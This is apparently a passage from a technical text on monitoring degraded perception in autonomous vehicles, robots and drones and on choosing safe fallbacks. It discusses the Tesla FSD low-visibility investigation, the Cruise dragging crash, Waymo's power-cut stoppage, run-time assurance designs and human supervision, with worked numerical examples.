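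A monitor can also compare two sensors, or two networks, that observe the same scene. If the lidar reports an object 12 metres ahead and the camera reports clear pavement, one of them is wrong. The comparison works only when the two have different weaknesses. The Chicago robot's three sensors all missed the same glass, so comparing them would have shown no disagreement.

Consistency checks look for changes over time that real objects can't make. A pedestrian can't turn into a bicycle, vanish and reappear within a second, so such a check might have flagged the changing labels before the Uber crash in Tempe. It would miss a steady error, such as labeling a crouching person "litter bin" in every image.

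A consistency check can also miss slow changes, because when fog thickens over ten minutes, each image looks much like the one before. Engineers can catch these changes by comparing current detections with a fixed reference. Suppose the delivery robot passes the same lamp posts every evening and normally detects them at 40 metres. If tonight it doesn't detect them until 8 metres, its detection range has fallen, whatever the cause. This check directly measures detection range, which the task depends on. But lamp posts may be easier to detect than people, and on a new street the robot has no record to compare with.

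### Three monitors on the same runway images

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The system's main network, a small version of the YOLOv5 object detector, draws a box around the runway in each image. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, drew an extra box, or drew a box that matched the runway's true position too loosely. By this strict standard, the network got 20.2% of the images wrong.

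One monitor checked operating conditions by comparing the aircraft's position and tilt with the limits for a normal approach. The design domain also required clear daylight, but this monitor couldn't check for it because the dataset has no weather information. Another checked for unfamiliar images by measuring brightness, colour saturation, pixel variety and the amount of edges. The last rejected an image when the main network's internal values fell outside the ranges recorded during correct detections.

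The table gives the results as shares of all 2,212 images. The final column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Wrong images accepted | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
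| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images and caught almost half of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about two-fifths of the errors. The system was wrong on 17.7% of the images that got through, only slightly less often than with no monitor. Only the monitor of internal values clearly beat chance, since the system was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected, nearly twice the overall rate.

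Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But the gains from any set of monitors that reject different images would partly add up, even if the monitors rejected images at random. In fairness, the check on operating conditions is meant to keep the system within its domain, and the network doesn't necessarily get an image from outside that domain wrong. The test set also included many views from outside the normal approach, which a well-flown aircraft would rarely produce.

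The team then degraded the test images in five ways, each at three strengths, without changing the recorded positions. The check on operating conditions could not respond to these changes, so the team tested only the other two monitors. The next table converts some of the results into shares of the wrong and correct images.

| Degradation | Images the network got wrong | Errors caught by the unfamiliar-image monitor | Correct images it rejected | Errors caught by the internal-value monitor |
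|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

In heavy fog, the unfamiliar-image monitor rejected nearly every image, whether the network got it right or wrong, so it was in effect detecting fog. This is correct if fog is outside the design domain, but an airline that wanted to land in fog would get almost no use from the system. In light fog, the monitor rejected a larger share of the images the network got right than of those it got wrong, so a rejection was not a useful sign of whether the network had made a mistake. Medium blur was the most dangerous case in the table. The network's error rate nearly doubled from its original 20%, and each monitor caught only about one error in six.

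The internal-value monitor did worst in heavy noise, where the network got 82% of images wrong and the monitor caught 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that this type of monitor is sensitive to the same disturbances as the network it monitors. It also examines the boxes that the network draws, so it may have nothing to examine when the network misses a runway entirely.

Dario and colleagues think the monitors reject good images too often for safety-critical use. Their experiment used one small network, synthetic images and fairly simple monitors, so more sophisticated monitors may well do better. Anyone buying a monitor can still ask for the same three figures (errors caught, errors missed and good results rejected) in each condition, and compare them with the figures from rejecting results at random.

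### Tesla's low-visibility investigation

The best-documented dispute about a degradation monitor on public roads concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed that evaluation and upgraded the case. The closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

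In a second document with the same title, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, with six more incidents to examine. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the agency must take this step before it can proceed to a recall. The analysis is not a finding that the cars are defective.

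Tesla created the monitor in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Elon Musk said at the time that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than signal. Removing radar also took away a different kind of sensor that the software could have checked the cameras against.

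The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. That is a weak result, because the other six would have happened anyway and the three might not have been prevented. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about the updated monitor as well as the original. In March it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

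The nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails, because there is no crash to report when it works and the driver takes over in time. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how often the cars met fog, dust or glare, and how often the monitor responded.

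In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for the degradation monitor's counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses, the threshold at which it triggers, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data. NHTSA also asks how far away the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. An operator could use almost the same questions to judge any deployment.

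The letter also refers to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone, and wants the test records and internal discussions behind it.

Tesla says that the system can't drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). On that view, a driver who is watching the road can see the fog without an alert. Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if it does, cameras would still have to see through fog and dust.

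The argument about driver responsibility is weaker when the company tells drivers that the conditions don't matter. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a Tesla post saying FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk saying it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether such statements are accurate. The agency says the circumstances of the crashes suggest drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to step in. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, had already questioned Tesla in 2025 about a promise that an update would reduce the need for driver attention.

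The investigation had no published outcome by the autumn. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes it as still under way. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) had given Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the reduction of false alarms. The deadline for the other answers, including the monitor's response times, remained 12 August.

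### A time budget for the alert

A monitor that detects every patch of fog is still useless if it does so too late. In its July letter, NHTSA therefore asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured stretch of road after it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged and to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. These intervals and the driver's response time must together fit within the time available.

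Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) when a fog bank comes into view 150 metres ahead. It will reach the fog in 5 seconds. The monitor needs 2 seconds to recognise the fog, and the system takes another 0.5 seconds to decide and alert the driver. Assume the driver then takes 4 seconds to regain control, though real drivers vary widely.

| Event | Time since the fog came into view | Position of the car |
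|---|---|---|
| Fog comes into view | 0 s | 150 m before the fog |
| Monitor recognises it | 2 s | 90 m before |
| System alerts the driver | 2.5 s | 75 m before |
| Driver is in control | 6.5 s | 45 m inside |

The driver takes over 1.5 seconds too late, already in the fog and still at full speed.

Meeting the 5-second deadline wouldn't be enough either, because the car should slow down before it enters the fog. Braking at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s to 16.7 m/s, the safe speed in fog from the earlier stopping-distance example, takes about 52 metres. The driver therefore has to take control before the car has travelled 98 metres from where the fog comes into view, which gives them 3.3 seconds. Even if the monitor alerted the driver instantly, a driver who needed 4 seconds to take control would be too late.

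The general requirement is

R ≥ v·(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + (v² − u²)/(2a)

where R is the distance at which the condition becomes visible, v is the car's speed, u is the safe speed inside the condition, and a is the braking rate. The three times are for recognition, for the decision and alert, and for the driver's response. With the numbers above, R has to be about 247 metres. If the fog becomes visible only at 150 metres, the highest speed that satisfies the formula is 21 m/s (47 mph). An operator could impose that limit whenever fog is forecast.

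The operator could instead have the car slow down as soon as the monitor recognises the fog, without waiting for the driver. If the car starts braking after 2.5 seconds, it has 75 metres left and needs only 52 to brake.

Glare may reduce the distance R to zero. A car that comes over a crest into a low sun loses its view at once, and no entry speed then satisfies the formula. During the 6.5 seconds until the driver has control, the car covers 195 metres with impaired cameras. The monitor can't warn of this in advance unless something other than the camera predicts the glare.

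These sums also mean that a tester should count a monitor's alert as a success only if it arrives before the deadline. An alert half a second before impact may count as a correct detection in the developer's statistics, but it gives the driver no chance to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots and other machines that act physically, similarly warns that monitoring protects little when it detects a deviation too late, or when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene.

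### Setting the threshold

A developer can usually make a monitor respond sooner by lowering its threshold, but this also causes more nuisance alerts. When degradation is rare, most alerts can be false even if the false alarm rate is low, as with rare targets. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 1 minute of driving out of 1,000, and the monitor catches 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will give more than ten false alerts for every true one. Someone who drives for an hour a day will get a false alert every day or two, and many drivers will learn to ignore the alerts.

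Raising the threshold might cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, so that about two alerts in five would be true, but the monitor would then detect only 70% of the dangerous minutes. Neither setting is good, and only a better monitor can reduce both false alarms and missed dangerous minutes at once.

Developers can also require the evidence to persist before the monitor responds, so that the shadow of a bridge doesn't trigger it. This reduces nuisance alerts but leaves less time to react. A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 60 metres during a 2-second wait for confirmation.

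Each response should usually have its own threshold, because some responses do more harm than others when they are unnecessary. Under the rule used earlier for identifications, a system should act when the probability of degradation exceeds C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). Suppose the expected harm from continuing at full speed in poor visibility (C_FN) is 100. If the harm from easing off the accelerator unnecessarily (C_FP) is 1, the car should ease off at a probability of about 1%. If the harm from an unnecessary alert is 10, because it makes the driver less likely to heed the next one, the car should wait until about 9%. The car would then often begin to slow before it alerted the driver. Hard braking needs stronger evidence still, because it risks a rear-end collision.

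In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off: what the company changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms easier to tolerate, but drivers are more likely to overlook a true one, particularly if they aren't looking at the screen. Tesla may have good reasons for the change, and NHTSA asks for the studies behind it.

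### When the monitor shares the blinded camera

A monitor that relies on an impaired camera may lack the evidence to detect the impairment. Fog can hide a stopped lorry and leave a smooth grey image that looks like an empty road under a dull sky. The object detector then reports nothing ahead, and a monitor that checks the detector's output finds nothing unusual.

A monitor can still be useful when it shares a camera with the network it checks. In the runway experiment, simple image measurements caught every error at the highest levels of brightness, focus blur and noise. They had more trouble with milder changes, where the network was already making more mistakes but the image still looked fairly normal. If visibility worsens gradually, a monitor like this may respond only after the car has been driving on poor data for some time.

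Engineers can make a system that monitors a car's camera less dependent on the camera itself by giving it other evidence. The car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, then use a map to predict whether the next bend will point its cameras into a low sun, although this prediction doesn't account for clouds. If radar continues to detect vehicles after the camera has lost them, that is strong evidence that the camera is at fault. Cars ahead can also report fog over a data link, if they have one.

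The monitor can still share other dependencies with the system it watches. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power among those that supposedly redundant parts may share. If the monitor runs on the same computer as the detector, an overload could delay both. The car should therefore treat a lack of reports from the monitor as a fault, just as a railway signal turns red when its power fails.

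### A sensor that bounds its own error

Satellite navigation for aircraft has a much stronger monitor. The receiver calculates how large its position error could plausibly be and flags itself as unusable when that figure exceeds a limit.

A receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and correct its clock. With a fifth, it can check whether the measurements agree, and with a sixth it can usually work out which satellite is wrong. For landing approaches, aircraft often also use a service such as WAAS in the United States or EGNOS in Europe. Its ground stations are at precisely surveyed points, so they can compare the position the satellites give with the true one. The service then broadcasts corrections and an estimate of the error remaining in each satellite's signal.

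The receiver combines these estimates with the satellites' positions to estimate σ, the standard deviation of its vertical error. It multiplies σ by 5.33 to get the vertical protection level. If the errors follow the assumed bell-shaped distribution, the true error exceeds this level about once in 10 million cases. The receiver does a similar calculation for horizontal error.

For a satellite-guided approach down to a decision height of 200 feet, the usual limits on position error are 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically. The system must warn the crew within 6 seconds if the error may have passed a limit, and the chance that it fails to do so must be no more than 2 in 10 million per approach. If σ is 5 metres, the vertical protection level is 26.7 metres, which is within the limit, so the crew can continue. If a satellite drops out and σ rises to 7 metres, the level becomes 37.3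 metres and the receiver withdraws the guidance. The actual error may be only a metre, but the receiver can no longer rule out a dangerous one. Most camera monitors, by contrast, raise an alarm only when they detect signs of a fault.

This bound depends on decades of measurements of a fairly short list of causes of error, such as satellite clocks, orbits and signal delay in the upper atmosphere. But an attacker who transmits a consistent set of false signals can make the receiver compute a wrong position without raising the protection level, unless other equipment detects the attack.

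Learned vision has no equivalent bound yet, mainly because nobody has a comparable list of the causes of a neural network's errors. These errors depend on the whole scene, including object shape, background, lighting and how closely these resemble the training images. There are no surveyed reference stations for the view ahead of a car. The network also produces a single answer from the image, while a navigation receiver has several separate distance measurements it can check against one another.

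Conformal prediction can bound a network's error, and researchers have applied it to runway detection. But limiting the error rate to 1 in 10 million would take about 10 million independent calibration cases from matching conditions. Images of the same runway aren't independent cases, so Dario and colleagues kept all the images of each runway on the same side of their split between training and validation. Their 2,212 test images covered only 79 runways.

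Until such a bound exists, an operator can use a cruder one. The operator uses tests in each condition to find the shortest range at which the system reliably detected the important objects. The car assumes that range whenever it can't rule the condition out, so a car that can't distinguish light fog from heavy fog drives as if the fog were heavy. Like the navigation receiver, it will sometimes give up performance when nothing is wrong.

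## What the system does when it can no longer see well enough

A degradation monitor's alarm is useful only if the system can do something safer than carrying on. Whatever it does will rely on the sensing that remains. If the delivery robot slows down in fog, it must still detect a person within its shorter stopping distance. Designers should therefore list what each fallback has to detect, as they did for the task itself.

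### Fallback options and the sensing they need

The table starts with the options that keep most of the task going.

| Fallback | What the system must still detect | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue more slowly | Obstacles within the shorter stopping distance | The sensors miss the object at any range, or slowness keeps the vehicle in danger for longer |
| Continue in a restricted part of the design domain | Its location, and the condition that sets the limit, such as rain | The vehicle leaves the restricted part without registering it |
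| Ask for remote help | A scene clear enough for a person to interpret, and a working data link | The operator gets the same fogged image, answers late or loses the link |
| Stop in place | Its own speed and direction, and preferably what is behind it | It stops on a crossing or in fast traffic |
| Move to a safer place | Its location, free space along the whole path, and anyone beside or under it | It moves into somebody it has not detected |
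| Abort | Whatever it needs to abandon or undo the task | It has passed the point where it can turn back |

A system often needs more sensing to move to a safer place than to slow down, even though moving means giving up the trip. Aborting can require little sensing. A pilot abandons a landing by climbing away, which takes height and engine power but no view of the runway. A software agent aborts by reversing its changes, so it needs an accurate record of them. If it just stops partway, it may leave a customer charged for an order that doesn't exist.

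Stopping in place can cause a crash on a road, even though it seems like the safe default. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by Brettin, of the Technical University of Braunschweig, and several colleagues. In it, a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. This was unsafe under the simulation's assumptions.

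Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in about 11 metres. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of about 24 metres to avoid hitting it. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the driver needs only about 7 metres, but the car travels 30 metres before it stops, and its sensors must be able to confirm that those 30 metres are clear. A car with some remaining view of the road can therefore stop more gently than one with none.

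### Simplex and run-time assurance

Engineers can build the switch to a fallback into the structure of the system. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a simple controller stands by while a complex one does the work. Aviation engineers call the general pattern run-time assurance. In a car it could work like this:

1. The engineers build a trusted controller that does very little, such as braking within the lane, so that they can check it thoroughly.
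2. They calculate the recoverable region, which contains every combination of speed and distance from which the trusted controller can still keep the car safe.
3. As the car drives, the complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command several times a second.
4. A separate module predicts where that command could put the car by the next check, assuming the worst. If the car would still be in the recoverable region, the module lets the command through.
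5. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over immediately, while it can still succeed.
6. The complex controller gets control back only when the car is well inside the region again.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and the trusted controller brakes at 6 m/s². Braking from that speed takes 33.3 metres. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, it also has to allow for the complex controller accelerating at 3 m/s² until the next check. In that time the car would cover about 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 34.3 metres to stop. The trusted controller must therefore take over when the lorry is about 36.4 metres away. The engineers can work this out without understanding the neural network, as long as they have a limit on what the car can do in a tenth of a second.

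Many American F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind to keep them from hitting the ground. A human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The system, which uses no machine learning, predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The ground is an unusually easy obstacle because it stays where the map shows it. If a car's sensors miss the lorry, the module calculates a comfortable margin and the trusted controller never takes over. Engineers can partly allow for this by treating the edge of the current detection range as an obstacle. If fog cuts reliable detection to 20 metres, the same calculation limits the car to about 14.6 m/s (33 mph). This works only if the degradation monitor reports the shorter range correctly, and it doesn't help when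 the sensors miss an obstacle through clean glass.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

A second design puts the fallback inside the perception system. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany that can stop using one or all of its neural networks while the car is moving.

1. Several different neural networks each produce a list of the objects around the car, with their type, position and orientation. One may use a camera and another lidar.
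2. A function monitor calculates a "safe zone" around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. It ignores objects outside the zone, where mismatches are common and rarely matter.
3. Inside the zone, it compares the lists. If they differ in an object's type, distance or size by more than a limit that engineers derived from a hazard analysis, it raises a flag.
4. A voter excludes the network that disagrees with the majority, and the software merges the other lists.
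5. Meanwhile, an anomaly monitor looks for anything in the camera image that differs from the training data.
6. If it finds something, a switch replaces the networks with a path that uses no AI. This path groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.
7. The car then continues with restrictions or stops. A remote operator can change its driving mode, stop it or drive it.

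The system also records each event so that engineers can retrain the networks on it.

Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network labelled the box a truck, while the lidar network didn't assign it to any vehicle class. When the box came within the safe zone, the function monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. There was no majority because the test used only two networks, so it couldn't show whether voting would exclude the network that was right.

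In the other test, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. The team retrained the network on the recording and repeated the scene. The network then recognised the person, and there was no alarm or emergency stop. Recognition improved, but Aslam and colleagues don't report how the car then avoided the person. The network had also just trained on this scene, so it may not recognise someone lying on a different road.

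These tests were qualitative and gave no figures for missed hazards or needless stops. The team tested each monitor separately and has not yet validated the switch to the non-AI path, the main fallback. That path may also perform poorly in the scene that activates it. A rule that detects upright cylinders could fail to classify a person lying down, though it may still register an obstacle. The path also depends on lidar, so heavy rain could weaken it along with the lidar network.

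### Starting while a safe manoeuvre is still possible

A fallback that works can still start too late. Suppose fog is thickening so that a car's detection range falls by 3 metres every second. Pulling over takes 12 seconds and needs a range of at least 60 metres throughout, and the monitor and software take 2.5 seconds to respond. The alarm has to come when the range is still

60 + 3 × (2.5 + 12) = 103.5 metres

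At that range the car may be driving well, so the alarm will look unnecessary. If the car first waits 10 seconds for a remote operator, the alarm has to come at 133.5 metres.

Remote help can also take a vehicle somewhere it has no fallback. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that reaches a construction site outside its design domain and calls an operator, who guides it through. If the data link fails halfway, the car's own software has to make it safe in a place the software wasn't designed for. The car might hit a worker or brake hard in front of the car behind.

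The vehicle's maker can't guarantee a connection, even with a second network, because it doesn't control the phone masts or how busy the network is. Brettin and colleagues therefore define a separate design domain for remote operation, based on what the vehicle can do without a connection. An operator may drive or assist the vehicle only where it can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, meaning a manoeuvre that aims to reach a minimal risk condition. When the vehicle nears the edge of that domain, it must either return control to software that can handle the conditions or begin the manoeuvre while it is still inside.

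They illustrate this with a highway where the speed limit is 80 km/h. In sunshine, the car drives itself. In rain, an operator may drive it remotely, because the car can still make itself safe if the link fails. In snow, neither may drive it. The authorities might refuse the car permission to use the road at all in winter.

A car that can make itself safe in rain or among roadworks needs much of the automation that remote driving was supposed to avoid, and Brettin and colleagues concede that such a system would in effect be SAE Level 4. Its task is still easier than a complete driving system's, because it only has to end the trip. Their rule limits the commercial appeal of remote driving but removes a gap in the safety case. They suggest that leaving the domain may be justified to rescue people in a disaster, when the alternative could be worse. The proposal is conceptual, with no vehicle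 tests, and one of the four researchers works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars.

### The Cruise pull-over of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless Cruise car performed a fallback maneuver that badly worsened a pedestrian's injuries. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from two outside reports, one by lawyers and one by engineers. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. A twentieth of a second after that, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

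According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software's response to a collision depended on features such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. In many cases the car pulled out of traffic, and in others it stayed still. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated, found that the car pulled over in the pedestrian incident because the software mistook the collision for a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* notes that the car also failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, where moving would achieve little.

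All the sensors were working. A wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car's own body hid much of her from the lidar. The car stopped only because she was physically resisting its movement. The left front wheel began to spin, the software treated the slip as a fault, and the car came to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that resistance, it could have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet.

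Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should briefly wait for them, and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He thinks public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged the designers to make the car clear the road quickly. Following his advice would block more lanes, which is reasonable when the car can't identify what it has hit.

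Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the car would have stayed still with the update. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Engineers would be unlikely to encounter such a rare event in ordinary test driving, so they have to stage it, for example with a dummy lying on the ground in front of the car.

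Tests of a fallback should reproduce the conditions that trigger it. Suppose a car pulls over safely in 99% of tests in clear weather but only 80% in fog. If nine in ten of its fallbacks happen in fog and the rest in clear weather, the success rate in use will be about 82%. Testers should cover the lens or weaken the lidar signal before triggering the fallback, and also test it with a wrong map position and no data link. The fallback also needs its own checks that can stop it. The wheel-slip check served this purpose for Cruise by accident, and it helped because it didn't depend on the cameras or lidar.

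### Waymo's stoppage in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars had a different problem on 20 December 2025, when too many of them requested help at once. A substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark. Some cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing and did not cross, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them.

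Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. During a power cut one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They also sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and in some cases the slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

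By Waymo's account, the cars could handle dark traffic signals, but there were too few staff to answer their confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced these requests early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The account omits the number of requests, the number of staff and how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't tell how many more staff were needed.

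An invented example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 20 operators each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. A fleet of 800 cars normally sends 10 a minute. In a power cut, each moving car reaches a dark signal every 2 minutes and asks about one signal in five, so it sends a request every 10 minutes on average. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the operators can answer. The queue therefore grows until only 400 cars are moving and sending 40 requests a minute, while the other 400 stand still, each waiting about 10 minutes for a reply.

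Doubling the staff would help, but the company would have to pay the extra people to wait for rare emergencies. It may be cheaper to let one person confirm a power cut for every car in the district, or to stop sending cars there. The company should also decide in advance where a car should wait, and for how long before it does something else. A car that requests confirmation before entering a junction can at least wait without blocking it.

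Waymo announced that it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and that it would revise its emergency plans and its training for police and fire crews. Knowing about a power cut helps a car decide that a signal is really dark, but not whether a police officer is directing traffic by hand, as officers were that night. If the cars send fewer confirmation requests, they will rely more on their own perception at unusual junctions, and Waymo would need to test that as carefully as it tests whether the queue of requests gets shorter.

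Stopped cars can also block each other. According to an article from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, this happened with some robotaxis, so operators might have to free particular cars first. This is hard if the company treats each car as a separate case. A fleet needs enough stopping places for all its cars at once, since the empty bay that one car chooses may also be the best choice for the ten behind it.

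### When the task may resume

The operator also has to set the conditions for restarting. If the delivery robot stops when its detection range falls below 10 metres and restarts as soon as the range exceeds 10, drifting fog will make it stop and start repeatedly. Brettin and colleagues mention the same risk of rapid switching around a fixed limit on data-link delay. Engineers usually avoid this by making the restart limit stricter than the stopping limit. The robot might stop below 10 metres and restart only after it has detected lamp posts at 15 metres or more for five minutes.

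If something may have happened during the stop, the system needs more than better visibility before it resumes. A car that has had a collision should stay where it is until a person has checked around and under it, even if its sensors report no fault. German rules already require a remote operator to assess the situation after an autonomous vehicle's minimal risk manoeuvre. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a failure may leave a robot that handles objects unable to continue its original plan. A robot that has dropped a cup, for example, can't go straight on to the next step. A software agent that has paused for an hour should read the records again, because someone may have changed them.

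*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a system more autonomy only when engineers have tied each safety requirement to a measurable signal, a preset response and a named person responsible for escalation. The same conditions would suit restarting a system after it has stopped. After a stoppage like Waymo's, the company should also restart its cars in batches, because releasing the whole fleet at once could rebuild the queue.

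### When there is no safe place to stop

A fixed-wing aircraft, unlike a car, can't stop when its sensors fail. It may have to fly for another hour to reach a runway, so the equipment that measures its attitude, speed and height must keep working after a failure. Designers therefore fit several units and provide cruder backups. If the airspeed readings become unreliable, for instance, pilots can set a known combination of nose angle and engine power that keeps the aircraft flying safely. Handing control to the pilots works as a fallback only if they can work out what has failed, which the crew of Air France Flight 447 did not manage in 2009.

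Planners have to secure the landing place before departure. Aviation regulators require twin-engine airliners to stay within a set flying time of a suitable airport, and the limit depends on the aircraft and the airline's approval. For a small drone, the limit is usually the battery. Suppose a drone has 25 minutes of power, keeps 3 in reserve and flies at an airspeed of 15 m/s. If it flies out with a 5 m/s wind behind it, it covers ground at 20 m/s on the way out but only 10 m/s on the way back. The return takes twice as long, so the drone must turn back after about 7 minutes, long before it has used half its power. This turn-back point is another computed boundary, like the braking distance in the Simplex example, and an alarm that comes after it is too late for a return.

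A drone with rotors can also hover or land where it is. Hovering uses up the battery, and landing requires a view of the ground below. Returning home usually relies on satellite navigation, so jamming that triggers this fallback can also prevent it from working. The drone may then only be able to descend slowly using its gyroscopes and pressure altimeter, or release a parachute. Neither can steer it away from people it hasn't detected, so the operator has to choose a route where an uncontrolled landing is unlikely to hurt anyone.

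## Relying on a human to catch what the system misses

Many organisations make up for weak sensing by having a person supervise the system. A supervisor can close a sensing gap, but only under certain conditions:

- They have information that the system lacks, or better information about the same thing.
- They have enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act.
- They have the authority and the controls to stop the action.
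- They have practised on problems like the one they will face.
- Their workload leaves them enough attention for the task, but isn't so light that their mind wanders.

A human check can fail if even one condition is missing. Detectives in Detroit had authority and more than a year to investigate a theft, but they still arrested the wrong man.

### When the check depends on the machine's answer

Facial recognition software compares a face from camera footage with a database of photographs and returns the most similar ones. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop 15 months earlier. The software had matched a blurry still to his old driving-licence photograph, and the search report carried a warning that the match was only a lead and didn't justify an arrest. Detectives then showed a line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams, and he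 spent about 30 hours in custody. The contractor had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same footage, so her agreement with the software added very little evidence.

An eyewitness is a better check, but the software weakens that check too, because it selects suspects who resemble the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 70% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 7, raising a 50% chance to 88%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, raising a 50% chance to 54%. In 2023 a robbery victim in Detroit picked out Porcha Woodruff after a facial recognition match. Police arrested her even though she was eight months pregnant and nobody had described the robber as pregnant.

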